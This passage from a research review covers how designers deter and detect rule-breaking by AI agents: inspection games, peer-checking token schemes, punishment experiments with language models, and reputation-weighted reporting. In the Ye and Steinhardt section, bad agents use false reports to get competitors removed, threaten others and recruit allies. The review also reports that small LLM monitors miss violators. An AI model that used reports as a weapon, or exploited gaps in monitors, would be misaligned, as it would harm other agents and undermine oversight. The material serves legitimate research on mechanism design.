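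A larger sanction would not reduce these violations. If the designer doubled the sanction to 80, it would inspect only 12.5 percent of visits, and makers would still violate at a rate of 10 percent, because that rate depends only on the cost of an inspection and the benefit of a catch.

The designer does much better by committing to inspect slightly more than 25 percent of visits. Makers then lose more than they gain by violating, so they stop, and the designer loses only about 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 per visit. It inspects almost exactly as often as before, but makers now know it will keep inspecting even when there is nothing to find. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves this result for a general class of inspection games, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the wider theory.

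In this example, commitment benefits the designer only if a violation does it more than 5 units of harm. With 25 percent inspections, the designer gains an average of 0.25 × 20 = 5 per violation from catching violators, so it would profit from violations if they harmed it less than this. This could happen if the designer keeps the fines, which is a reason to pay them to someone else.

Makers must also be able to check that the designer carries out the inspections it promised, since it may be tempted to skip them when inspecting a compliant robot looks like a waste of money. *Recursive Inspection Games* suggests using a "roulette wheel", a random device with a verifiable probability, to decide when to inspect. A designer could also hire its inspectors on fixed contracts, so it saves no money by leaving them idle.

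A fixed number of inspections is less effective, because makers can wait until the designer has used them up. Suppose the designer has one inspection for three days, and a violator it catches loses 30 and has to leave. By the paper's formula, the designer should inspect on the first or second day with probability 1/6 each, and on the third with probability 2/3. The maker complies until the inspection and then violates on every remaining day, which still averages half a violation over the three days. An independent draw for each visit avoids the problem, if the designer is able to carry out several inspections in a row occasionally.

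### The risks of commitment

When deterrence works perfectly, nobody breaks the rules, so any sanctions still imposed are mistakes. In Qazi's example, honest providers fail 5 percent of audits, so about 5 percent of them are on probation at any time. If they had to pass three audits to return to good standing, it would be 14 percent. If the designer quietly cancelled these penalties, violators would have a reason to claim that their own penalties were mistakes too. The designer can instead include an appeal procedure in the announced rules. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) find that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still complies when an inspector announces its procedure but sometimes raises false alarms.

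An automatic rule can also penalise agents for being right. In *TRUST* (2026), a proposed framework for decentralised AI services, human auditors risk part of their deposit whenever their vote differs from the consensus. An auditor who spots a fault that most others miss may lose money. Dissenting also lowers the auditor's reputation score, which makes a penalty more likely the next time they dissent.

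A threat that the designer cannot withdraw or adjust may take too many resources to enforce. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) compares an enforcer that commits to the same level of investigation for every offence with one that waits to see how serious the offence is. The committed enforcer investigates small offences too much. The one that waits gives offenders a reason to limit their offences to attract less attention, much as a robot might take one tool instead of five to avoid a thorough search. Leshem and Tabbach find that waiting is better when sanctions are low, because announcing more investigations then deters little.

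They suggest that this may help explain why violence in Mexico increased after President Felipe Calderón committed the government to a campaign against drug trafficking in 2006, but they do not test this explanation against others. Their argument also assumes that the enforcer cannot commit to a response that depends on the offence. A program can easily make such a commitment for any violation the designer has anticipated.

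Violators can commit first too. Avenhaus and colleagues considered this unlikely, because someone who plans to break the law cannot openly promise to. Leshem and Tabbach reply that an offender can commit without a promise, by acting visibly and irreversibly. A maker could, for example, deliver a hundred robots that have no routine for returning tools. If the designer has not yet committed to punishing them, and doing so would lower its payoff by 3, it may put up with them. If it has already committed, both sides keep losing until one rebuilds its robots. Kreps and Wilson analyse a similar contest in which each side suspects that the other may never give in. It becomes a game of chicken, in which each side usually holds out for another round in the hope that the other will yield. The designer should therefore publish its rules before makers start building.

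Finally, makers may not believe that the designer has committed itself. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, modify Kreps and Wilson's model so that a tough monopolist chooses its own commitment and challengers see this choice with a small chance of error. Every challenger then enters despite the threat. In equilibrium, challengers are already sure what a rational monopolist would commit to, so they dismiss any contrary sign as an error. Since its commitment can't change their minds, the monopolist has no reason to commit to costly fights.

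This result depends on challengers being so sure of their theory that they disregard nearly perfect evidence. Adolph and Wolfstetter also exclude commitments to act at random, such as inspecting with a set probability, and note that allowing them might preserve the value of commitment. Even so, a designer should let makers verify its commitment directly instead of relying on an announcement. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models believe an announced penalty, a question covered in a later section.

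## Detecting violations and relying on other agents to report them

A designer that has committed to punishing violators still has to find them. The detection probability depends on who watches the agents and whether the watchers gain by looking carefully and telling the truth.

### Central monitoring and monitoring by agents

The designer can do the monitoring itself. The AMELI software, for example, gives every agent a "governor", a program that filters all its messages. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) points out that the system's owner bears the cost of such schemes, either by running extra programs or by paying some agents to watch the others. Fines can cover this cost only if violators stay to pay them.

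A central monitor can look at everything, but a cheap one will miss violations. Ye and Steinhardt had a small language model, GPT-5 mini, look for violations in simulations with AI agents, and compared its verdicts with a more thorough review by a more expensive model. Depending on the environment, the small model missed 20 to 24 percent of the violators that the thorough review found, and the review judged 3 to 12 percent of the agents it flagged to be compliant. The small model could read the agents' written reasoning, which the operator of a real platform often cannot.

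Agents can often notice violations with less effort than the designer because they are already where the violations happen. A robot that finds an empty hook knows at once that a tool is missing, but it may not bother to report this. In pilot runs of one simulation, Ye and Steinhardt found that agents concentrated on their own task and rarely reported rivals, even for obviously harmful behaviour, so they added a reminder to the agents' instructions. They suggest that a platform could also require each agent to review a randomly chosen agent every few rounds. Getting honest reports is harder, since agents may be competing with those they report.

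### Paying agents to check each other

Alechina and colleagues design a system in which agents monitor each other without the designer having to pay them. Their example is a website whose norms forbid agents from posting abusive comments and copyrighted images, and somebody could sue the site over a violation. Publishing a post gives its author a utility of 1, and checking another agent's post reduces the checker's utility by a smaller amount α.

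Suppose first that a share b of all posts breaks the rules by accident, and that these violations bring no advantage to the agents that post them. An agent pays one token to post, and a volunteer checks the post. If the volunteer finds a violation, the site discards the post and pays the volunteer 1/b tokens. Otherwise, the volunteer receives nothing. With b = 0.2, a checker earns 5 tokens for one post in five, or one token per check on average, which equals the price of posting. Agents that want to post therefore have a reason to volunteer and to check carefully, because a checker that approves posts without reading them earns nothing.

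The tokens circulate among the agents. The author's token goes to a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent pays the checker's reward. If the designer collected and paid out the tokens itself, a run of successful checks would put too many tokens into circulation, and agents that have plenty of tokens do not volunteer. A run of unsuccessful checks would leave authors unable to pay.

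Each agent volunteers whenever it has fewer than k tokens. Alechina and colleagues prove that, for some threshold k, no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by behaving differently, provided there are enough agents and they are patient enough. If the system has few enough tokens, some agent is always willing to check, so the site never publishes a violation. Enforcement can be perfect here because accidental violations keep happening however closely the agents check, so checking is always worthwhile.

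Nobody checking anything is also an equilibrium, so the designer should announce the threshold it wants agents to use. In simulations with 1,000 agents, an average of two tokens each and a threshold of five, the distribution of tokens stabilized after about five rounds per agent, even from a very unequal start. Checking is worthwhile if a published violation does enough harm. The expected harm per post without checks is b times the harm of a violation, while checking loses the agents b in discarded posts and α in effort. If b = 0.2 and α = 0.1, checking is worthwhile once a violation does more than 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 units of harm.

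### When violations are deliberate

Now suppose authors choose whether to break the rules, and a bad post that gets through is worth κ > 1 to its author. Alechina and colleagues prove that perfect enforcement is then impossible. If checkers caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. Checkers would then have nothing to find, so they would approve posts without reading them, and authors could safely break the rules again. The inspection game has no equilibrium without violations for the same reason.

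The designer can still make violations as rare as it likes. After an author submits a post, the system has it checked with probability 1 − 1/κ. If κ = 4, it checks 75 percent of posts. A bad post then gets through a quarter of the time and is worth 4 × 0.25 = 1 on average, the same as a good one. Authors are then indifferent between the two, so any share of bad posts is compatible with equilibrium. The designer picks a tolerable share β\*, such as 1 percent, and sets the reward at 1/β\* = 100 tokens, so that a check again earns one token on average.

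To hold the share of bad posts at β\*, the system tracks the actual share β and checks each post with probability 1 − β\*/(βκ). If β rises to 2 percent in the example, the system checks 87.5 percent of posts, and agents no longer gain from violations. If β falls to 0.5 percent, it checks only half of them, and violations become attractive again. The designer has to encourage a few violations so that the checkers still have a reason to check. At the target rate, the site publishes a quarter of the bad posts, or 0.25 percent of all posts.

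The checks have to be this frequent because a violator loses only the post. Alechina and colleagues don't use fines because agents could escape them by rejoining under another name. A designer that held deposits could check less often. If it took 6 from a violator's deposit, checking 30 percent of posts would be enough in the example, since 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.

Leaving and rejoining does not help a violator in the token system either, because newcomers start without tokens and cannot post until they have some. Two agents could agree that one will break the rules so the other can collect the reward. But the system randomly picks both the checker and the agent that pays the reward, so even a large group of conspirators would pay the reward as often as it collected it.

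However, the scheme assumes that a violation is a single act which a checker can recognise with certainty and prove at almost no cost, so false accusations never succeed. The assumption is reasonable for a copied image, but not for a misleading advertisement, which its author and the checker may judge differently. It also doesn't hold for the ban on dividing a market, which firms break only over many rounds.

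### Why agents leave enforcement to others

Without such payments, enforcement is itself a dilemma. If one robot spends five minutes making a violator return a drill, all the robots benefit from better compliance later, so each would prefer that another robot spend the time. Benefiting from enforcement without contributing to it is called *second-order free-riding*.

*Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* describes a 1986 simulation of 20 agents that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used to study this problem. Each agent had a level of boldness, which determined how readily it broke the norm, and a level of vengefulness, the probability that it would punish a violator. Strategies that earned more became more common over time. Axelrod concluded that punishing violators was not enough on its own to sustain the norm. He then added a *metanorm*, under which agents also punish those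 who fail to punish a violator. This gave agents a strong incentive to become more vengeful, and boldness declined.

Suppose that an agent loses 1 point by punishing another agent and 3 points by being punished. Under a metanorm, an agent that sees a violation does better to punish it if the chance of being punished for not doing so is more than one in three. But the metanorm also needs enforcers. Axelrod avoided this regress by assuming that agents punish non-punishers as readily as they punish violators. Without that assumption, an agent could punish violators to avoid being punished itself, but leave others to punish the non-punishers.

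*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) concludes from this line of research that a population has to retain some punishers, or violators will take over. It also describes *indirect reciprocity*, in which agents respond to each other's reputations and nobody has to accept a loss to punish others. A designer that relies on uncontrolled agents instead of hardwired punishers needs to know whether those agents will accept a loss to punish violators.

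### Language models that can pay to punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with groups of seven language model agents that played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first chose between a group whose members could sanction each other and a group without sanctions. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

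In the sanctioning group, each agent could then spend up to 20 more tokens. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from another member, and each token spent on a reward gave another member 1. Agents earned 52 tokens per round if they all contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. But in a group of seven, each token in the pot returned 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that contributed it.

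Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared the models with people who had played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and others. For the choice of group, the human figure covers only the final rounds, while the models' figures are averages over the whole game.

| | Average contribution out of 20 | Share choosing the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |
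| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| **o3-mini, low reasoning** | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

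Llama contributed as much as the human players and joined the sanctioning group as readily, but like every other model it mostly used rewards, while people punished more often than they rewarded. A reward leaves the group's total unchanged because it only moves a token from one member to another, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys four tokens in total. But an agent that gains more by free-riding than it would receive in rewards has no reason to change. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence at all.

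The o1 and o3 models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, contributed less than the others. The o1-mini model contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of cases. In one round it wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff because its group could not enforce cooperation. An agent that reasons like this might contribute more if it faced sanctions, but o1-mini usually chose the group without them. If a designer makes enforcement optional, the agents that most need deterring may therefore opt out.

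All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the experiment ran from January to March 2025. The researchers ran o1-preview and the high-reasoning version of o3-mini only once each, so those two rows are especially uncertain.

### Later tests

More recent experiments suggest that many models will pay to punish but do it badly. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with small models that anyone can download. Punishment again cost 1 and removed 3. The typical model bought punishment in 97 percent of its runs, so second-order free-riding was not the main obstacle. Yet the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53 percent of the endowment.

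Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and did not change in the two models that never punished. But low contributions may also provoke punishment, so this does not prove that the punishments caused the falls. The results may also depend on how the instructions are worded. Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

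Punishment also failed to raise contributions in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did mainly punish low contributors, as deterrence requires, but contributions still fell slightly. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports a simulation in which punishment worked as it does among people. Contributions rose after the first punishments and stayed higher without any more, as one would expect if the agents had learned to anticipate punishment.

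Punishment does not always benefit people either. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. The option to punish raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment, but its costs outweighed the gains, so the groups' efficiency fell by 11 percent in the main set of experiments. Depending on the rules, the effect on efficiency ranged from a gain of 43 percent to a loss of 44 percent. The best predictor of this effect was whether players could talk to each other.

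With 20 tokens per player, an increase of 7 percentage points is 1.4 tokens, far less than the increase of about twelve tokens that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* used as its human benchmark. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the twelve-token increase is for the final round, but they suggest that the gap between people and language models is smaller than it first appears.

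Language models may also misjudge how others will react to a violation. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, found that six models predicted disapproval or punishment where people expected nobody to act. An agent with such beliefs might be easier to deter than the real risk of punishment would justify. But the researchers tested the models' predictions about people, and a model might not apply the same beliefs to its own conduct.

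*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight arrangements in a simulated market where 18 agents bartered goods and could cheat by keeping what they received without delivering their own goods in return. In one arrangement, agents could pay to sanction cheats. Mediation, in which agents can let a neutral program carry out a trade for them, was the most resilient. If the program delivers both sides of the trade, neither agent can cheat, so mediation is closer to regimentation than to deterrence. Ng and Shen's strongest attack reduced honest agents' payoffs by 13.3 percent, but the market survived.

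These experiments are a reason for a designer to keep punishment in its own hands and ask other agents only for information.

### Reporting as a weapon

Ye and Steinhardt studied systems in which agents report violations and the platform removes violators. They built three environments. In the first, agents advertise products on social media and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. In the third, fishing companies share a lake where the fish stock recovers only if they leave enough fish uncaught. The norms come from real documents, such as Meta's advertising policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds.

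Half of the agents were bad. In one version, these were the specially trained models described earlier, whose training data included insecure code and harmful advice. In the other versions, the researchers gave ordinary models one of three instructions: to win at all costs, to think about how to get rivals removed, or to use reports to get them removed.

Under Naive, the simplest mechanism, every report removes the reported agent. One of the specially trained agents wrote that it would report an agent with a competing product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few threatened to report others or tried to recruit allies against a third agent.

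In the fishery, the same agents mostly filed accurate reports. A company that overfishes harms everyone else on the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. On social media and in the chatbot contest, an agent gains from the removal of any competitor, even one that has broken no rule. But agents instructed to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

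### Checking reports and scoring reporters

The other four mechanisms check reports before acting on them. Under Checked, a very small language model examines the accused agent's recent actions and removes the agent only if it finds a clear violation. An agent can still file false reports at no risk to itself, so Backfire removes the reporter whenever the model rejects a report.

The remaining two mechanisms, RepVote and EscRepVote, give each agent a reputation score based on its past reports. RepVote calculates it as

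(2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

where v is the number of reports that the checking model confirmed and f is the number it rejected. An agent without a record starts at 2/3. When it reports somebody, its score counts towards a total for the accused agent, and the platform checks the accusation once this total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check, while agents with a record of false reports need support or persistence.

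EscRepVote penalises false reports more heavily, and each one costs more than the last. Its formula is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets the size of the penalty. Ye and Steinhardt use k = 3. An agent with two confirmed and two rejected reports scores 4/7, or 0.57, under RepVote. Under EscRepVote, the two rejected reports add 3 × (1 + 2) = 9 to the denominator, so the score is 4/14, or 0.29. Two reports from agents with this record trigger a check under RepVote, but EscRepVote requires three.

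The steeper penalty makes it harder to hide false reports among true ones. An agent that wants to keep its score from falling below 2/3 can file at most 100 false reports out of 300 under RepVote, but only 9 under EscRepVote. If every false report counted three times, the limit would be 42.

Ye and Steinhardt judge a mechanism by how much faster it removes violators than compliant agents. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better. The table shows the results for the specially trained bad agents.

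| | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| **Checked** | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| **Backfire** | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| **RepVote** | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| **EscRepVote** | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations of environment and type of bad agent. In eight of them, it also needed less computation for checks than Checked, because it ignores many reports from unreliable agents.

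In the chatbot contest, Backfire did worse than random removal. It removes an agent for a single rejected report, so it also removes good agents that make an honest mistake or whose true reports the checking model wrongly rejects. These errors occur even if bad agents rarely file false reports, and Backfire removes bad agents quickly only if they file many. When the researchers explicitly told the agents to use reports as a weapon, Backfire scored highest in all three environments. A designer who does not know what kind of violators to expect would do better with EscRepVote, which never removes an agent for a false report and only gives its later reports less weight.

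EscRepVote has a weakness that doesn't show within 15 rounds. Its penalty keeps growing, so the score of any agent that makes occasional mistakes eventually approaches zero. An honest agent with 950 confirmed and 50 rejected reports would score 0.95 under RepVote but 0.20 under EscRepVote. The designer of a long-running system could let old mistakes expire. The designer would also have to stop agents from registering again, because an agent with a score of 0.29 could return as a newcomer with 0.67.

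### What removal shows about deterrence

Ye and Steinhardt mainly measure incapacitation. Their score shows how well a mechanism separates violators from compliant agents when it removes them, but not whether the prospect of removal made anyone comply. An agent that breaks a norm even once is counted as a violator for the whole run, so one that broke a rule in the first round, saw others removed and then behaved well counts the same as one that never stopped. A mechanism that deterred every agent would have no violators to remove, so the score could not measure its success.

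The experiments offer some evidence that a threat alone was not enough. The bad agents broke the rules even though the instructions warned that violations could lead to suspension in the social media environment and to the loss of fishing rights in the fishery. The warnings may still have prevented some violations, but the study does not report how often the same agents would have broken the rules without them.

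The agents also learned little about how enforcement worked. They saw a list of banned agents, but the platform did not tell them who had reported whom or which reports it had confirmed. The standard instructions on reporting said that a report could get its target banned but mentioned no penalty for false reports. Without such a warning, Backfire could hardly deter false reports, however reliably it removed the agents that made them.

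Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future mechanisms could use milder sanctions, such as temporarily suspending an agent or limiting how often it may act. These would do less harm to wrongly accused agents but weaken the incentive to comply. Violators would also remain in the system after a first sanction, so researchers could observe whether it changed their behaviour.

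## Steering agents that learn from experience

Some agents cannot respond to an announced threat. A robot that learns only from its own rewards estimates what each action earns and updates the estimate after every try. If returning tools has earned it 2 per meeting and its first attempts at keeping them earn 10, it will keep them more often, because neither number reflects the threat. It learns of the punishment only when a punisher first leaves it with −5. This is true even if its maker has read the announcement, as long as the maker lets the robot work out its behaviour by itself.

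Unlike a rational agent, a learner has to break the norm and receive a lower payoff before it has a reason to stop. The designer's punishers must therefore carry out the threat, and in a way that lowers the learner's estimate of the violation's value rather than that of some other action.

### A teacher and a student

The second half of the 1996 paper by Brafman and Tennenholtz studies this problem with one controllable agent, the teacher, and one learner, the student. They repeatedly play a game in which each has two actions. The teacher knows the payoffs and sees the student's actions, while the student starts out knowing nothing about the payoffs. The teacher wants the student to choose the good action as often as possible and, at first, disregards the effect on its own payoff.

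How hard this is depends on the student's payoffs. The table gives an example of each kind of game, listing the student's payoff for the teacher's first action and then for its second.

| Kind of game | Good action earns | Bad action earns | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trivial** | 4 or 3 | 1 or 2 | Nothing is needed |
| **Solved by one fixed action** | 3 or 2 | 6 or 1 | Always play the second action |
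| **Hopeless** | 3 or −2 | 5 or 6 | Nothing helps |
| **Like the prisoner's dilemma** | 5 or −10 | 10 or −5 | Respond to what the student does |

In the last kind of game, the bad action is better for the student whatever the teacher plays, so the teacher cannot steer the student by always playing the same action. Steering may still be possible, because the student earns more from the good action at its best (5) than from the bad action at its worst (−5). If the teacher could always match the student's choice, the student would earn 5 for cooperating and −5 for defecting, and would learn to cooperate. But the two choose at the same time, so the teacher has to predict the student's move. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that every game outside the first three kinds has this structure, apart from ties and the labelling of the actions. The warehouse game is one of these games.

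### The best possible teacher

A *Markov decision process* is a model of a decision maker that moves between states. In each state it receives a reward and chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. The decision maker tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less. Standard methods can compute the best action for every state.

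Teaching fits this model if the student's next state depends only on its current state and the two agents' actions, if its state determines the probability of each of its actions, and if the teacher knows that state. For a simple learner, the state is its list of estimates. The teacher's reward in each state is the probability that the student cooperates there. If γ is the teacher's discount factor, a teaching policy is worth

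Σ γᵏ × (probability that the student cooperates in round k).

With γ = 0.99, a student that always cooperated would give the teacher a value of 100. If the teacher's best policy with some student yields only 60, no other teacher with the same moves in the same game can do better. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore treat this value as a property of the learning algorithm that measures how far any such teacher can influence the student. A designer that could also fine the student might achieve more.

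### A learner without memory

The experiments used a prisoner's dilemma in which the student earns 10 if both cooperate and −6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 13 and the other −13. The first student, a *blind Q-learner*, cannot see the teacher's actions or remember its own. It has one estimate q for each action, and after earning R from an action it updates that estimate to

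0.9q + 0.1R.

The student usually picks the action with the higher estimate but sometimes tries the other. The *temperature*, T, controls how often. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(q/T), where q is the estimate for that action. If the estimate for defecting is higher by 3, the student still cooperates 27 percent of the time at T = 3, but only about once in 400 rounds at T = 0.5.

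To compute the best teaching policy, Brafman and Tennenholtz divided the possible pairs of estimates into about 40,000 states, and the computation took 12 hours on a workstation of the time. At temperatures of 1 or below, the policy made the student cooperate almost always. At higher temperatures the student chooses more randomly, which makes it harder to predict and influence, and the policy's success dropped abruptly at around 2.5. When the temperature started high and fell over time, the policy again did very well.

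This policy requires the teacher to know the student's estimates. A teacher without that knowledge can play *tit-for-tat*, repeating whatever the student did last. This worked badly, probably because the student earns a high reward for violating the norm and a punishment for returning to it. Suppose the student defects once, earns 13, and then goes back to cooperating. The teacher now defects in response to the earlier move, so the student earns −13 for cooperating. If its estimate for cooperation was 10, the update rule lowers it to 7.7.

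A more lenient variant of tit-for-tat defects only after the student defects twice in a row. A single violation goes unpunished, but the student also earns 10 when it returns to cooperation. Brafman and Tennenholtz observed that it can be better to let the student get away with one violation than to make cooperation look so bad that the student hardly ever tries it again. The lenient variant did better than tit-for-tat, though neither did well. Pairing the student with a second, identical learner produced up to about 80 percent cooperation at low temperatures.

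### A learner that looks ahead

The second student, an ordinary *Q-learner*, remembers the last round and keeps separate estimates for each way that round could have gone. It updates an estimate using the reward it just earned plus 0.9 (the discount factor) times the value it expects from the next situation. A later punishment can therefore lower the value it assigns to the violation that led to the punishment.

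Even with a memory of one round, this student would need about 10¹⁸ states, far too many to compute the best policy. But tit-for-tat now rewards cooperation and punishes defection. If the student cooperates forever, it earns a discounted total of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If it defects forever, it gets 13 once and −6 in every later round, for a discounted total of 13 − 54 = −41.

At a fixed temperature above 3, tit-for-tat produced almost 100 percent cooperation. Exploration made the blind learner harder to steer, but it helped here because a student that has just defected must accept −13 in one round of cooperation to get the teacher to cooperate again, and it must try this to learn that doing so is worthwhile. A second Q-learner was a better teacher than tit-for-tat at very low temperatures. It was also better when the temperature fell over time, because the student then spent most of the run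 at a low temperature.

Giving the student a longer memory made the results worse. Tit-for-tat depends only on the last round, so the extra memory just spreads the student's experience over more situations. Brafman and Tennenholtz also tried the lenient variant on a student that remembered two rounds, and it did considerably worse than tit-for-tat.

They also give a quick test of whether tit-for-tat will work. Let a and b be what the student earns by cooperating when the teacher cooperates and defects, and c and d what it earns by defecting in the same two cases. Early on, the student does each about half the time, and so does a teacher that copies it. Counting only the current round and the next, cooperation looks better to the student if

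DIF = a + b + γ(a + c) − [c + d + γ(b + d)]

is positive, where γ is now the student's discount factor. In the experimental game with γ = 0.9, this comes to

−3 + 0.9 × 23 − [7 + 0.9 × (−19)] = 17.7 − (−10.1) = 27.8.

In runs of 10,000 rounds with various payoffs and discount factors, most students with a DIF above 8 cooperated more than 65 percent of the time, and almost all of those with a DIF below 0 cooperated less than 20 percent of the time. The test was unreliable between 0 and 8. The warehouse game has a DIF of 11.3 when γ = 0.9, so tit-for-tat would probably work there, but the DIF is only 0.5 when γ = 0.5. A designer therefore needs to know how far ahead the learner looks as well as its payoffs.

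### Teaching while working

In the last experiment of the 1996 paper, the teacher must do a task as well as teach. It and the student push a block for 10,000 rounds, and each can push hard or gently. If both push hard, each gets 3, and if both push gently, each gets 1. If only one pushes hard, it gets 2 and the other gets 6. This is the second game in the table above, so the teacher can make the student push hard by always pushing gently itself. But then the pair makes at most 10,000 of a possible 20,000 hard pushes.

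The teacher did much better by pushing gently for a certain number of rounds and then switching to hard pushes. After the switch, the student could earn 6 by pushing gently, but it still expected about 1 and rarely tried. It also learned slowly, with a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1, so one gentle push that earned 6 would raise its estimate only from 1 to 1.005. Performance changed sharply if the switch came slightly before or after the best moment. Two learners without a teacher made only 7,618 hard pushes.

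### How often to punish

Becker's argument for rare, large fines is weaker against a learner that uses the update rule from the 1996 experiments. In the earlier example, where a violation gains 10, one policy fines half of all violations just over 20 and the other fines one in a hundred just over 1,000. The learner pays its first fine after two violations on average under the first policy, and after a hundred under the second. Until then, every violation gives it more evidence that breaking the rule is profitable.

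When the designer finally imposes the large fine, the learner may not try the violation again for a long time. With a learning rate of 0.1, a fine of 1,001 lowers its estimate for the violation from 10 to about −90. But a mistaken fine can deter compliance in the same way. If a robot earns 0 by complying and the designer mistakenly fines it 1,001, its estimate for compliance falls to about −100, and it may stop complying. A mistaken fine of 25 would lower the estimate only to −2.5.

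Frequent, moderate punishments therefore suit a simple learner better. Leniency helps if punishment arrives late or is often mistaken, because the punishment may then fall on the good action. The designer also can't retire its punishers once the learner complies, because a learner that keeps exploring will occasionally try the violation again, and each unpunished attempt makes the violation look more attractive.

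### Programs that learn to shape other learners

In the 1996 study, people worked out how to teach. *Opponent shaping* trains an agent to influence the learning of others. The first such method, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, is *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its own settings, θ₁, to raise its payoff V(θ₁, θ₂) while treating the other agent's settings, θ₂, as given. LOLA instead raises

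V(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the other agent's next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, so the calculation includes the effect of the agent's behaviour on what the other agent learns. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts, LOLA agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to play tit-for-tat, which nobody had programmed.

LOLA requires the other agent's learning rule and looks only one learning step ahead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which extends the approach to language models, describes how later methods avoid both limits through *meta-learning*, in which the shaping agent learns from experience how its actions change the other's behaviour over a long period. *LOQA* (2024) instead assumes that the opponent chooses actions with probabilities based on their estimated values, much as the 1996 students did.

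*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reduces shaping to one extra term in an ordinary learning rule. The formula, given in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), uses each agent's *advantage*, which is how much better an action is for that agent than its average. The extra term multiplies the agent's recent advantages by the other agent's current one. This produces a graded form of tit-for-tat, favouring actions that help the other agent if the first has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the other agent if the first has done worse. The method works with more than two agents and when agents see only part of their environment.

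In opponent shaping, the shaping agent learns to raise its own payoff, which is a weakness for a designer who wants it to enforce a norm. The designer has to make that payoff depend on compliance.

### Learners that ignore later punishment

Much recent work assumes less about how agents learn. An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action against the same moves by the others. A *no-regret* algorithm keeps regret per round close to zero in the long run, whatever the others do. Many common learning algorithms do this.

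Measuring regret as if the other player's moves were fixed is a serious limitation for deterrence, because it ignores retaliation. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) gives the example of two tit-for-tat players in a prisoner's dilemma who cooperate and earn 0.6 each per round. Always defecting would have earned 1.0 per round against the same record of cooperation, so each player's regret grows by 0.4 per round, even though the other player would have retaliated.

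Punishers that retaliate in later meetings therefore cannot deter such a learner in the warehouse. In every meeting, keeping tools earns at least 5 more than returning them, so each time the learner complies, its regret relative to always keeping tools grows by at least 5. To keep its average regret near zero, it must comply in a shrinking share of meetings, even if all the other robots are punishers.

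*Policy regret* takes the others' reactions into account. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and Marinov, 2018) shows that in some settings an agent cannot do well by both measures. The designer should therefore find out which measure, if either, an agent's algorithm keeps low.

The same limit applies to a more specific family of algorithms, which favour the actions with the highest total payoff so far but keep some probability on the others. Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, prove that another player can steer such a learner to any mixture of the learner's actions, just by choosing its own moves, if and only if two conditions hold. The steering player must have a strategy that uses all of its own actions and leaves the learner indifferent between the learner's actions, and the steering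 player's moves must be able to shift the learner's relative payoffs in every direction.

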